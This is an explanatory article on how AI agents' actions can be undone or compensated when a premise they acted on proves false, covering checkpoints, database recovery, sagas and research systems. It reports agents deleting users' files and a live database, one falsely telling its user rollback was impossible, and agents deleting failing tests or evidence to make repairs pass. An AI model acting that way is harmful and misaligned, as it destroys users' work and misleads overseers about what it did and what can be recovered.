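# Reversing an AI agent's actions when a belief they rested on proves false

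## What an agent must put right when a belief it acted on proves false

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. It chooses each action based on what it believes. When one of those beliefs proves false, correcting it does not undo the actions that rested on it, which have already changed something outside the agent. The agent, a person or another program must find out which actions those were, then reverse them, offset them or leave them as they are. Database engineers and logicians were working on parts of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s.

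In July 2025, for example, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from some earlier coding experiments into a new folder. *Incident 1178*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, reports that the agent's command to create the folder failed, and that the agent then issued a series of move commands as if the folder existed. A news report in the database describes the agent as operating on a "false premise". When the files could not be found, the agent reviewed its commands and concluded that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", according to a message reprinted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*. Attempts to reverse the moves reportedly failed too.

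Some of this is disputed. Gupta argues in his analysis, which he says he wrote with the help of AI, that because the destination folder didn't exist, Windows gave every file the same new name, so each file overwrote the one before and only the last survived. Commenters on Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage mirrors, objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto one name, but they never settled where the files went. There is somewhat better support for the sequence of events, in which one command failed and the agent assumed it had worked, then ran later commands that depended on it. That account also rests on Gupta's log and the agent's own reading of it.

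### How one action's result becomes the next action's premise

A language model on its own only turns text into text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds tools, such as a file editor or a connection to a payment service, and a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its requests to use the tools. In the loop that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes, the harness sends the user's task to the model, and the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request such as an instruction to run a given command. The harness runs it, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and feeds the result back to the model as text. The model then issues its next call. One session can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

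Many agents also have a memory that outlasts the session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) uses the wider term "persistent state" for everything an agent carries forward, including notes, summaries, lists of open tasks, permissions and stored credentials. This state can directly affect what the agent does. A saved preference may determine the details of a tool call without anyone checking it again, and the agent may rely on an old summary over fresh evidence just because its search finds the summary more readily.

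The model sees only text about the disk or bank account it acts on. After it issues a command to create a folder, the harness returns a confirmation, an error message or nothing, and the model must judge from that alone whether the folder exists. If it concludes that the folder exists, its next command will name the folder as a destination, so that command rests on a belief about the result of the first.

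*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Gupta's. An agent running GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history is tracked by the program Git. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed and produced no output. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong place. There was no sign of the mistake until step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository there.

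This kind of error is common. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Human annotators, working from a model's drafts, marked the error that decided each run's outcome. The most frequent cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or its surroundings. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, while the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer such errors. But the delay matters whatever the rate, because the agent keeps acting until someone notices the error, and all of that work then has to be sorted through.

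### Premises, effects, the record and the world

A *belief* here is a statement that the agent treats as true in its later steps, whether it appears in the model's written reasoning or in a saved note. The word implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life. A *premise* is a belief that the agent relies on when it takes an action or forms another belief. An *effect* is a change that an action makes outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent email or a new row in a database.

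A *dependency* links a belief or action to a particular premise it rested on. Dependencies can form chains. For example, "the folder exists" supports "the files are now in the folder", which might support "the old folder is safe to delete". An action at the end of such a chain can seem unrelated to the belief at the start. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must stay traceable to the stored state that authorised them. However, across the 435 works they coded, they found that researchers focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how to govern or recover it.

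The terms *record* and *world* come from *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The record is what the harness shows the agent of its own past actions, the replies it received and its notes. The world is the actual state of files, databases and other parties. The record describes the world, but the description may be wrong.

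A confirmation can be quite reliable about what an action did and still be no evidence for the belief behind it, and this can happen without anyone setting it up. Pakhomov and colleagues looked at runs on a benchmark in which an agent fills the slots of a plan, for instance by choosing a meal or a venue for each part of a week. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that the agent declared done, more than a third, the environment held a wrong value that a reply in the agent's own record had confirmed as set. The reply was accurate, because the agent had set that value, but it didn't show that the value was right. Confirmations were also reliable about writes on a second benchmark, built around everyday applications, where all 72 successful writes that the researchers checked had reached the database.

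### A worked example

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle customer support. On Monday the agent misreads a page on a carrier's website and comes to believe P, "parcel 17 is lost". It then takes five actions because it believes P, and a sixth action the same day that is unrelated to P.

| Action | What the agent did on Monday | What the action rested on | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Marked the order as lost in the shop's database | P | Exactly reversible |
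| A2 | Refunded the customer 240 euros | P | Compensable, by collecting the money again |
| A3 | Ordered a replacement for 150 euros | P | Compensable until Wednesday, by cancelling for 10 euros |
| A4 | Emailed the customer about the loss | P | Irreversible once the customer has read it |
| A5 | Moved 40 pending orders to another carrier | P, and also a separate notice that the first carrier has suspended the route | Compensable, by new bookings |
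| A6 | Corrected another customer's address | A request unrelated to P | Exactly reversible |

On Tuesday the shop learns that P was false all along. This differs from a case where the parcel was lost on Monday and turned up on Tuesday. If nobody does anything, the shop will have paid out 390 euros over a parcel that was never missing, and its database will still list the order as lost.

### Finding, deciding and acting

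Repair can't begin until someone knows that the premise is false, and that is hard to detect. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read the early part of each run and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. When the problem was a false premise, this monitor caught 15% of cases given only the task's name, and 32% given the task's requirements as well. In the shop, the false premise is already known, and three tasks remain.

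Someone has to find what depended on P. The time of an action is a poor guide, because A6 happened on the same Monday as the rest. The content of an action can also mislead, since A5 concerns 40 other orders and need not mention parcel 17. The search should cover beliefs as well as actions. If the agent had saved a note that this carrier loses parcels, that note would also depend on P, and it could affect next month's decisions, long after the shop had sorted out the refund.

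Someone then has to decide what is still justified. A5 depended on P, but it also has *independent support*, meaning evidence that does not depend on the failed premise. P's failure does not weaken the carrier's notice about the suspended route, which may be reason enough to leave the 40 orders where they are. Moving them back merely because P had failed would be *over-invalidation*, which means withdrawing something that was still justified. Leaving the order marked as lost would be *under-invalidation*, which means keeping something that is no longer justified.

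The agent still has to act on the rest, here A1 to A4. How it does so depends partly on cost and timing. Cancelling the replacement on Tuesday saves 140 euros, and cancellation is no longer possible after Wednesday, so it may deserve attention before the database row, which can wait. The shop might also let an effect stand although nothing justifies it any more, because reversing it would cost more than it is worth.

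Repairs also rest on beliefs that may be false. Collecting 240 euros from the customer is right only if the refund went through. If the payment service rejected the refund and the agent missed the error, the repair would take money from someone who never received any. The record is not enough to rule this out, so someone has to check whether the customer actually received the money.

The three tasks should be distinguished because success at one is little evidence of success at the others. A shop could have a complete list of everything that rested on P but no way to recall an email. Or it could be able to restore every row in its database from a backup without knowing which rows to restore.

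### Three kinds of effect

An effect is *exactly reversible* if the earlier state can be restored exactly. Changing the order's status from "lost" back to "in transit" does this for A1, as long as nobody has acted on the wrong status. If a colleague read the row on Monday evening and filed a claim with the carrier, restoring the row does not withdraw the claim.

An effect is *compensable* if a new action can offset it without restoring the exact earlier state. Collecting the refund again restores the shop's balance, but the customer's bank statement now shows two extra entries, and the customer may have been counting on the money. Cancelling the replacement leaves the shop 10 euros short. Compensation usually leaves some difference like this, and whether it matters depends on whom it affects.

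When an effect is *irreversible*, nobody can restore the earlier state or fully compensate for the change. The shop can help by sending a second email to say that the parcel is on its way after all, but the customer has still read the first one. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a leaked credential, which the recipient can't unread. The owner can limit further harm by changing the password, but that doesn't undo whatever the recipient has already done.

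Zhong and colleagues also collected public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking users' files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were unrecoverable. People are more likely to post about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

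Even the agent that caused an effect may not know at the time whether it can be undone, and may wrongly believe that it can't. In another incident of July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a database belonging to the user Jason Lemkin and told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. ITPro reports that he found the rollback worked. Fortune (2026) describes a later case in which a setup mistake on a new laptop led an agent's automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete, and it erased a live production system. The owner recovered his data with help from support staff at his hosting provider, Amazon Web Services.

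### Five views of how to put things right

Engineers and theorists have proposed quite different ways of going about the repair, and for the shop they come to this:

- Restore an earlier state: return the shop's systems to a checkpoint, a state saved before the agent formed the belief P, and continue from there.
- Compensate action by action: go through what the agent did and, for each step that needs it, run a new action that offsets the old one.
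- Track dependencies: store what each belief and each database write rested on, so that when P fails a program can follow the links and withdraw whatever has no other support.
- Revise beliefs and replan: change the agent's beliefs only as far as the news about P requires, then make a fresh plan from the world as it stands on Tuesday.
- Delay effects: hold back the refund, the replacement order and the email on Monday until someone or something has confirmed that the parcel is lost.

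## Restoring an earlier state: rollback and checkpoints

The simplest way to deal with a false belief is rollback, which returns everything to how it was before the belief formed. If there is a checkpoint from before the mistake, nobody has to know why the agent acted, list the actions that rested on P, or work out how to reverse each one. Restoring the checkpoint undoes every later change to the state it covers, including changes nobody would have thought to look for, such as a note in which the agent recorded that this carrier loses parcels.

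Database engineers worked out the most careful way to restore an earlier state, and developers of coding agents have since adopted looser versions. In both settings, rollback undoes only the changes inside a certain boundary, so its value depends on how much of the damage is inside that boundary.

### Transactions and write-ahead logging

A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a unit, so that either all of its changes take effect or none do. Weikum and Vossen (2002), in *Transactional Information Systems*, use the example of a transfer between bank accounts. If the system fails after taking money from one account but before adding it to the other, the money is lost. A transaction ends either when it *commits*, after which the database must keep its changes even through a crash, or when it *aborts*, in which case the database undoes any changes made so far.

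This is hard because a database changes its data in memory first and copies the changed pages to disk later. After a crash, the disk may hold changes from unfinished transactions and lack changes from committed ones. Databases handle this with *write-ahead logging*. For every change, the database logs a record with enough information to undo or repeat it, such as the old and new values. The record must reach the disk before the changed page does, so the database can always undo changes that are on the disk. All of a transaction's records, including the one that marks its commit, must reach the disk before the database confirms the commit, so it can always repeat the changes it has confirmed.

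### How ARIES recovers a database

The best-known method for recovering a database from such a log is ARIES, which C. Mohan and colleagues at IBM published in 1992. Log records have sequence numbers, and each page of data carries the number of the last change applied to it. Imagine that the shop's database crashed on Monday with these four records in its log:

| Record | Transaction | Content |
|---|---|---|
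| 1 | T1 | Order 17: status from "in transit" to "lost" |
| 2 | T2 | Another customer's address: from old to new |
| 3 | T2 | Commit |
| 4 | T1 | Order 17: refund due from 0 to 240 euros |

T1 had not committed when the crash came. On restart, the database makes three passes over the log:

1. *Analysis.* The database reads forward from the last summary it saved of its own activity. (Database engineers call this summary a checkpoint too, although it contains no copy of the data.) It works out which transactions were unfinished, here T1, and which pages may lack changes on disk.
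2. *Redo.* It reads forward again from the oldest change that might be missing and reapplies each change that a page lacks, which it can tell from the page's number. It does this for T1 as well, so the database is back exactly where it stood at the crash.
3. *Undo.* It works backwards through the changes of the unfinished transactions and puts back the old values, first for record 4 and then for record 1. For each reversal it writes a *compensation log record*, which describes the reversal and points to the next change still to undo.

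Databases write compensation log records in case the machine crashes again during recovery. If the database has reversed record 4 and logged the reversal as record 5, the redo pass repeats that reversal on the next restart. The undo pass then follows the pointer in record 5 straight to record 1, so it never undoes a reversal. Despite the name, these reversals restore the exact old values, which a compensating action such as a refund does not.

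After a crash, ARIES keeps a change if its transaction committed and undoes it otherwise. If T1 had committed before the crash, ARIES would have restored the status "lost", because the log has no information about where the parcel is. In the worked example, A1 had committed long before Tuesday. To return to a state from before a commit, the shop has to load an older backup and, if it has kept the log, replay the log up to a chosen moment.

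### Why databases avoid cascades

Undoing a change is harder once another transaction has used it. Weikum and Vossen illustrate this with two processes that work on the same number. If the number is an account balance that starts at 200 euros, their history looks like this, with a commit added at the end:

| Step | T1 | T2 | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 200 | | 200 |
| 2 | Adds 100 and writes 300 | | 300 |
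| 3 | | Reads 300 | 300 |
| 4 | Aborts, and the database restores the old value | | 200 |
| 5 | | Subtracts 100 and writes 200 | 200 |
| 6 | | Commits | 200 |

The balance should be 100, because the only transaction that went through withdrew 100 euros. It is 200 because T2 started from a balance that included T1's deposit, which no longer exists. In database terms, T2 *reads from* T1, meaning it read a value T1 had written. A schedule (the order in which the database interleaves the steps of different transactions) is *recoverable* if a transaction commits only after every transaction it read from has committed. This one isn't recoverable, since T2 committed and T1 never did.

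A database could meet this condition by making T2 wait before committing. But if T1 then aborted, T2 would have to abort too, and so would any transaction that had read from T2. This is called a *cascading abort*. A database can avoid cascades by letting transactions read only committed values, but restoring old values can still go wrong. In another of Weikum and Vossen's examples, a value is 1, T1 changes it to 2, T2 changes it to 3 and commits, and then T1 aborts. Neither transaction read an uncommitted value, but restoring the value from before T1 would erase T2's committed 3. *Strict* schedules also prevent this by not letting any transaction read or overwrite a value until the transaction that wrote it has ended. Weikum and Vossen consider strictness the most practical of these conditions, and databases can enforce it with locks.

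With strict schedules, aborting one transaction never affects another, so the database can undo it without tracing which other transactions used its results. Databases leave committed work in place because people act on it. For example, a customer leaves with the cash once the bank has confirmed a withdrawal. Some researchers have built tools that undo selected committed transactions, but ordinary recovery doesn't undo them.

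Agents usually have no such protection. On Monday, P was rather like an uncommitted value, because nobody had confirmed it. Five actions still relied on it, and each took effect immediately.

### Saving an agent's files and processes

A coding agent mostly changes files, so Git is the obvious tool for undoing its work. According to *Checkpointing*, a page of Google's documentation for Gemini CLI, the program saves a checkpoint when the user approves a tool that edits files, before the tool runs. The checkpoint includes the conversation, the pending tool call and a snapshot of the project, which is stored in a hidden Git repository separate from the user's own. Restoring the checkpoint brings back the files and the conversation and proposes the same tool call again, which the user can run, change or ignore. The feature is off by default.

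Files may not be enough, because agents also start programs that keep running. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how much this matters. They took tasks that agents had already solved, replayed the recorded runs with one crash at a random point, and tried to resume from different amounts of saved state. These are the shares of runs that still ended correctly on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks:

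| What the system restored | Claude Code | iFlow CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13% | 8% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% |
| Conversation, files and running processes | 100% | 100% |

On SWE-bench, where the agent repairs code and only the final patch counts, the conversation and files were enough in every run.

Saving everything after every step is slow when many agents share a machine. With 96 sandboxes (isolated environments in which agents run commands) on one machine, Claude Code's tasks took 3.78 times as long. Crab instead monitors which files and processes each step changed and saves only those, while the agent waits for the model's next reply. Up to 87% of steps needed no checkpoint. The researchers labelled 2,063 steps by hand and found none where Crab had missed a change. Runs with a crash took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted ones.

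*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) made rollback fast enough for an agent to use constantly. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts a new writable layer on top, so rollback only requires switching layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running process and, on rollback, starts a new process from it. DeltaBox has to restore the files and the process together, because a program that keeps running after a file rollback may still have the contents of vanished files in memory. Rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 14.2 seconds for a simpler method that copied the files back and repeated the agent's earlier actions.

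So rollback inside a sandbox can be complete and use few resources. But Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox "undoes nothing remotely", and even inside the sandbox it doesn't save files outside the task folder.

### What the makers say their checkpoints leave out

The checkpoints in widely used coding agents cover less than these research systems do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints record only the changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so rewinding to one doesn't undo file changes made by shell commands. Rewinding also skips files that are links to other files, and it doesn't undo most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) or, normally, edits by the user or other sessions.

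Google gives a similar warning about the rewind command in Gemini CLI, which does not undo manual edits or changes made through the shell. Gupta's agent had moved his files with shell commands, so such a rewind would probably not have restored them. In documentation from July 2025, Cursor says its checkpoints track the agent's changes but not the user's. Both Cursor and Anthropic tell users to keep using Git for permanent history.

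Narrow coverage at least leaves other people's work alone. By contrast, GitHub warns that a rewind in its Copilot CLI restores the whole workspace. This undoes the effects of shell commands, but it also reverts the user's own edits and deletes every file created since the snapshot. Wider coverage can undo more of the agent's mistake, but it also destroys more unrelated work. Developers can't avoid this trade-off as long as the tool has no information about which changes belong to the mistake.

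### Choosing the checkpoint

Rollback doesn't require knowing why the agent took each action, but it does require knowing when the agent adopted the false belief, because the checkpoint must predate it. The most recent checkpoint often doesn't. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of trouble typically came well after the decisive error. An agent that saved its state after every step would by then have several checkpoints that already contained the error.

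The crashes in the Crab experiments don't test this, because the agents had been working correctly and the latest state was good. Wu and colleagues also looked at two runs in which the agent itself made mistakes. In one, an agent trying to start a virtual machine spent 17 of its 52 steps cleaning up after itself. They estimated that replacing each cleanup with a one-second rollback would have cut the run from 434 seconds to 307. But they calculated this from the finished run, so no agent had to notice that it needed a rollback or decide how far back to go.

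Zhang and Liu (2026) compared rules for choosing a checkpoint in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*. Unlike database theorists, they use "recoverability" to mean a system's ability to pick a justified place to resume and a permitted next action, or else to stop. In their experiments, a program edits a document or a table step by step and saves every version, whether or not it is approved for reuse. After a failure, one rule restores the newest version and another restores the newest approved version.

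In four scripted cases, the program was not supposed to reuse the newest version, but the first rule selected it every time. The same happened in all 20 cases with documents written by a language model and saved as real files. The researchers deliberately picked documents that failed a check, so these counts don't show how often the problem arises in practice. Every one of these runs still ended with a valid document because a later step repaired it. A good final result is therefore weak evidence that the agent resumed from a sound state.

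Zhang and Liu also measured how much work restoring a checkpoint saves compared with starting over. In 18 scenarios, the program failed at step 2, 4 or 8, after every earlier step had passed its check and received its own checkpoint.

| Step that failed | Checked steps kept by restoring | Extra attempts when restoring | Extra attempts when starting over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
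| 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

These numbers follow almost directly from the design, because there was always a good checkpoint just before the failure. The saving could be much smaller with a false premise. If the agent had formed the belief at step 1, and the checks tested only the document's format, all seven steps it kept might have to be discarded.

Real agents don't simply repeat their old steps after a rollback. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) compared recovery with and without certain checkpoints on 12 software-repair tasks. The first checkpoint protected 156.5 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds of recovery time. A second, one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work and saved no recovery time. They explain that a recovering agent works out its steps afresh, so the amount of work a checkpoint protects is a poor guide to the time it will save.

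Resuming from a restored state can also make an agent repeat an action with outside effects, such as a payment. In one group of Zhang and Liu's test cases, there was an approved checkpoint, but it was uncertain whether an outside effect had already occurred. Their rules required the program to stop in these cases, and it did in all 12 runs.

### When the damage is all inside the boundary

The Replit incident of July 2025 was well suited to rollback. The rollback covered Jason Lemkin's lost data, so he could recover it without establishing why the agent had deleted it. The agent had reportedly told him that a rollback was impossible.

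Lemkin could still have lost the data if he had believed the agent's mistaken statement and started again from nothing. After an incident like this, a user would do better to check the platform's own list of checkpoints than to ask the agent. Replit warns in its documentation that a rollback removes all later changes to the app but reverts the database only if the user selects that option. Users who go back too far can roll forward again, although not every attempt to recover ends as well as Lemkin's did.

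### Rolling back the shop

The shop is a harder case. On Tuesday it could restore its database to a checkpoint from Monday morning, before the agent formed the belief P. This would reverse A1 and return order 17 to "in transit". That status may be out of date, since the parcel could have arrived in the meantime.

The rollback also undoes A6, so the other customer's old address is back in the database and their next parcel will go to the wrong place. It also erases any orders that customers placed after the checkpoint. The shop could keep a copy of Tuesday's database and re-enter the good changes from it. But someone would then have to work out which changes were good, and the main advantage of rollback was avoiding that work.

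The rollback cannot undo A2, A3 or A4. The customer still has the 240 euros and the email, and the supplier still has the order for a replacement. The 40 bookings from A5 also remain with the other carrier, whatever the shop's database now shows. If the shop recorded the refund in the same database, the rollback has also erased that entry, and staff may no longer know there is money to collect.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rolling back only the agent's machine removes the report but leaves the database changes in place. The paper's system therefore records a reversing action for each remote change it supports, and runs those actions when it restores the local files.

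## Reversing actions one by one: compensation and sagas

The reversing actions in Planarian are examples of compensation. The shop needs them because most of its agent's effects are in systems it can't restore. Colombo and Pace's survey of the theory, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, describes a bookshop in the same position. While an order exists only in the bookshop's own computers, the bookshop can return to an earlier state. Once it has placed a shipping order with an outside company, it can't restore that company's systems, and the delivery may already be under way. It can then only take a further step, such as cancelling the shipment for a fee or, if it's too late for that, apologising to the customer.

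Compensation also leaves other people's work intact. Correcting the status of order 17 changes one row, whereas a rollback would also undo A6 and erase new orders. These are strong reasons to prefer compensation to rollback when an agent shares its systems with colleagues and customers.

### What a saga guarantees

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the *saga* in 1987 for tasks that take too long to run as a single transaction. A transaction that lasts for hours may keep other users waiting for the data it has locked. A saga splits the task into smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, and each one commits as soon as it finishes. Each also has a compensating transaction, C1 for T1, C2 for T2 and so on. (The last step doesn't need one, because the saga is complete once that step commits.)

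The guarantee is that one of two sequences will run:

- T1, T2, ..., Tn, if every step succeeds.
- T1, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C1, if the saga fails after step j has committed.

For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) showed in *ACTA* how to state these rules as dependencies between transactions. A compensation can't begin until the step it compensates for has committed, and it must commit if the saga aborts. The second rule doesn't allow for a compensation that fails.

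A saga provides weaker guarantees than a transaction. Other people can see the hotel booking and act on it before the saga cancels it. Even when every compensation succeeds, the result usually differs from the state before the saga began.

### Why a compensation doesn't put back the old value

Suppose a flight has 80 reserved seats and one step of a saga reserves another, which makes 81. Three other passengers then book, so the count is 84 when the saga fails. If the database restored the old value of 80, the count would omit the three later reservations, and the airline might sell those seats again. The right compensation subtracts one from the current count, leaving 83.

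It's harder to define a correct compensation in general. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) allows for types ranging from a traditional undo to actions designed for a particular application.

A strict standard would be that the final state must be the same as if the original action had never happened and only the later work had. Write S for the starting state, T for the action, L for the later work by others and C for the compensation. The standard is then

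C(L(T(S))) = L(S).

Two conditions are enough to meet it. First, when C runs immediately after T, it must cancel T exactly, so that C(T(S)) = S. Second, C and L must give the same result in either order. Together, these give C(L(T(S))) = L(C(T(S))) = L(S). The seat count meets both conditions, because adding three and subtracting one gives the same result in either order.

The standard fails when the later work was a decision that depended on T. Suppose a plane has 100 seats, 99 of them reserved, and the saga takes the last one. The airline then turns away another customer. When the compensation frees the seat, the count returns to 99, but without the saga she would have had the seat and the count would be 100. Adjusting the count cannot fix this, so the airline might settle for a weaker standard suited to its business, such as never selling more than 100 seats and offering any freed seat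 to the people it turned away.

The effects of an agent's actions often lead to decisions of this kind. For example, a colleague might file a claim with the carrier because the database lists order 17 as lost.

### Old values, repeated requests and failed compensations

Some information a compensation needs is available only when the original action runs. To cancel a flight, a program needs the confirmation number from the booking. To reverse A1 exactly, it needs the status "in transit", which the agent overwrote. A log containing the command "set status to lost" and the reply "done" doesn't include the old status. The tool should therefore save the old value in the same operation that replaces it. Before restoring that value on Tuesday, it should check that the row still contains "lost", because otherwise it could erase a newer update.

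Compensations must also be safe to repeat. An operation is *idempotent* if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Setting a status is idempotent, but collecting 240 euros isn't. If the shop's request for the money times out, the program can't tell whether the payment service received it, and trying again might take 480 euros in total from the customer. A common remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label the program attaches to a request and reuses when it retries, so the service can recognise the duplicate. Chang and Geng (2026) use such keys for outside calls in *Mnemosyne*, a system that checks an agent's proposed actions against fixed rules. They point out that the keys prevent a duplicate effect only if the outside service honours them.

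A compensation can also fail, for example because the supplier refuses to cancel or the customer's card has expired. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the program then notifies a human operator. It must also stop any later compensation that depended on the failed one. For instance, if nobody managed to unpack the books, the program shouldn't add them back to the stock count. Some formal languages allow compensations to have their own compensations, but Colombo and Pace say this is rarely needed in practice.

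### Who supplies the compensations when an agent chooses the steps

The programmer of an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a person or a program has to supply compensations for a sequence nobody planned.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses language models to write the compensating actions. In its main example, a person approves a plan for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne costing at most 5,000 dollars. The models then write code to make and cancel each booking, and a graph of which bookings depend on which. When a booking fails, the program uses the graph to find the other affected bookings and cancels them in reverse order. A separate agent checks each step's results before they are committed.

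SagaLLM was tested on four small planning problems in March 2025. In one, some friends have to reach a wedding venue by 3 pm, and at 1 pm an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had the driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although under the original plan he had arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM guards against such errors by logging completed actions where the planner can't rewrite them. The log is also useful for repair, since an agent can't compensate for actions it has lost track of.

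But in these problems compensation only meant changing a schedule, not recovering money or correcting an email. The paper compares systems case by case and doesn't give success rates for compensation. Chang and Geng leave formal verification of the compensation code to future work. Until someone does that, a model could write a faulty cancellation, and running it could cause a second real-world error.

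*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can be added to an existing agent and relies less on the model during recovery. The program intercepts each tool call and logs the inputs and the result. If a call fails, the program retries it when the fault looks temporary, and then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates for every action in the log, starting with the latest. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise a model has to work it out, as it did in most of the experiments.

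The most relevant test was a group booking. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the researchers had rigged the third booking to fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. These are the numbers of successful runs out of three:

| System | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary agent with instructions on recovery | 0 | 0 |
| SagaLLM | 1 | 0 |
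| RAC | 2 | 0 |

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's code to get it working. Still, no system could reliably cancel two flights, and the model with more reasoning ability did no better. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucinations are the cause, but newer models may well be able to cancel both flights reliably.

RAC looked better in a scheduling task where a machine broke down permanently. It ended acceptably in all three runs, while SagaLLM did so in two. When the researchers lifted SagaLLM's limits on tokens and planning rounds, it went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Perera and colleagues report that RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times as efficient in time and tokens on complex problems, although it used about twice as many tokens as SagaLLM on the group booking.

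RAC also has two stated limits that matter for the shop. It rolls back everything in the log and can't select only part of it. And if it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is meant to avoid raising an error that would interrupt an agent that had merely printed some text, which can't be unprinted. But if RAC found no compensation for A4, it would skip the email too, and might report a complete rollback while the customer still believed that the parcel was lost.

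### Refusing a harmful compensation

A compensation can do damage even when it runs as intended. Mnemosyne treats every action an agent tries to take, including a repair, as a proposal. A conventional program called the gate checks each proposal against declared rules and the current records, and only accepted proposals take effect. Two of the rules deal specifically with repairs.

Under one rule, the gate rejects a compensation that would leave a live record depending on a withdrawn one. Suppose the log contains the colleague's claim against the carrier, linked to the row that lists order 17 as lost. The gate would not let the shop withdraw that row's status until it had withdrawn the claim. In a test with seven dependency scenarios, Mnemosyne rejected five invalid compensations that the comparison systems accepted, and it accepted the two valid ones.

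The other rule is that a repair may not delete, reverse or hide the evidence that prompted it, unless the gate can verify that the fault itself is gone. Chang and Geng give the example of a coding agent that responds to failing tests by deleting them. Similarly, if the shop asked an agent to clear up the mismatch between the status "lost" and a new scan from the carrier, the agent could delete the scan. That would remove the mismatch, but the refund would stand and nobody would have a reason to look into it. In Chang and Geng's tests, each of two systems without this rule accepted 20 repairs that destroyed evidence. Mnemosyne accepted none of them and accepted all eight valid repairs.

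These results are less impressive than they look because the comparison systems lacked the rules being tested. Chang and Geng describe them as evidence that the gate works as designed, not as a contest between systems. A comparison with Temporal, an existing workflow engine, was closer to real use but had only four cases. Temporal committed one valid repair and three harmful proposals with ordinary safeguards, but only the valid repair when the gate was added.

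The researchers also put 40 repair proposals from four live models through the gate. It rejected 16, and none of the 24 it accepted broke any of its rules.

Mnemosyne can't detect a hazard that nobody has written a rule for, and it doesn't guarantee that its records match the physical world. If the agent had recorded "parcel 17 is lost" as an observation on Monday, and the shop's rules allowed refunds for lost parcels, the gate would have let the refund through.

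### Compensating for the shop's actions

On Tuesday, someone who already knows which actions rested on P could proceed as follows:

| Action | What to do on Tuesday | Money recovered | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Set order 17 to its current status | None needed | Any claim or decision based on "lost" |
| A2 | Collect the refund again | 240 euros | Two extra entries on the customer's bank statement |
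| A3 | Cancel the replacement | 140 of 150 euros | The 10-euro fee |
| A4 | Send a correction | None needed | The customer has read the first email |
| A5 | Leave the 40 orders where they are | None needed | The new bookings, which the carrier's notice supports |
| A6 | Leave the corrected address | None needed | The correct address |

The shop paid out 390 euros on Monday and gets 380 back, so the false belief costs it 10 euros and some embarrassment.

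The result depends on when the shop acts and what other people do. If the shop waits until Thursday, it can't cancel the replacement and will have spent 150 euros on an item it may not be able to resell. If it cancels in time but the customer doesn't return the refund, it recovers only 140 euros and loses 250.

A saga's reverse order doesn't help much in deciding what to do first. A2 and A3 don't depend on each other, so the shop can start with the cancellation, which has a deadline. It should then check that the refund went through and send the correction before it collects any money. A customer who sees an unexplained charge of 240 euros may dispute it.

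### Compensation needs the other party's cooperation

The shop can correct its own database without asking anyone. Reversing A2 and A3 depends on the customer, the payment service and the supplier. The supplier decides whether cancellation is possible, until when and at what price, and could later change those terms. A developer can't add a compensation that the other party doesn't offer.

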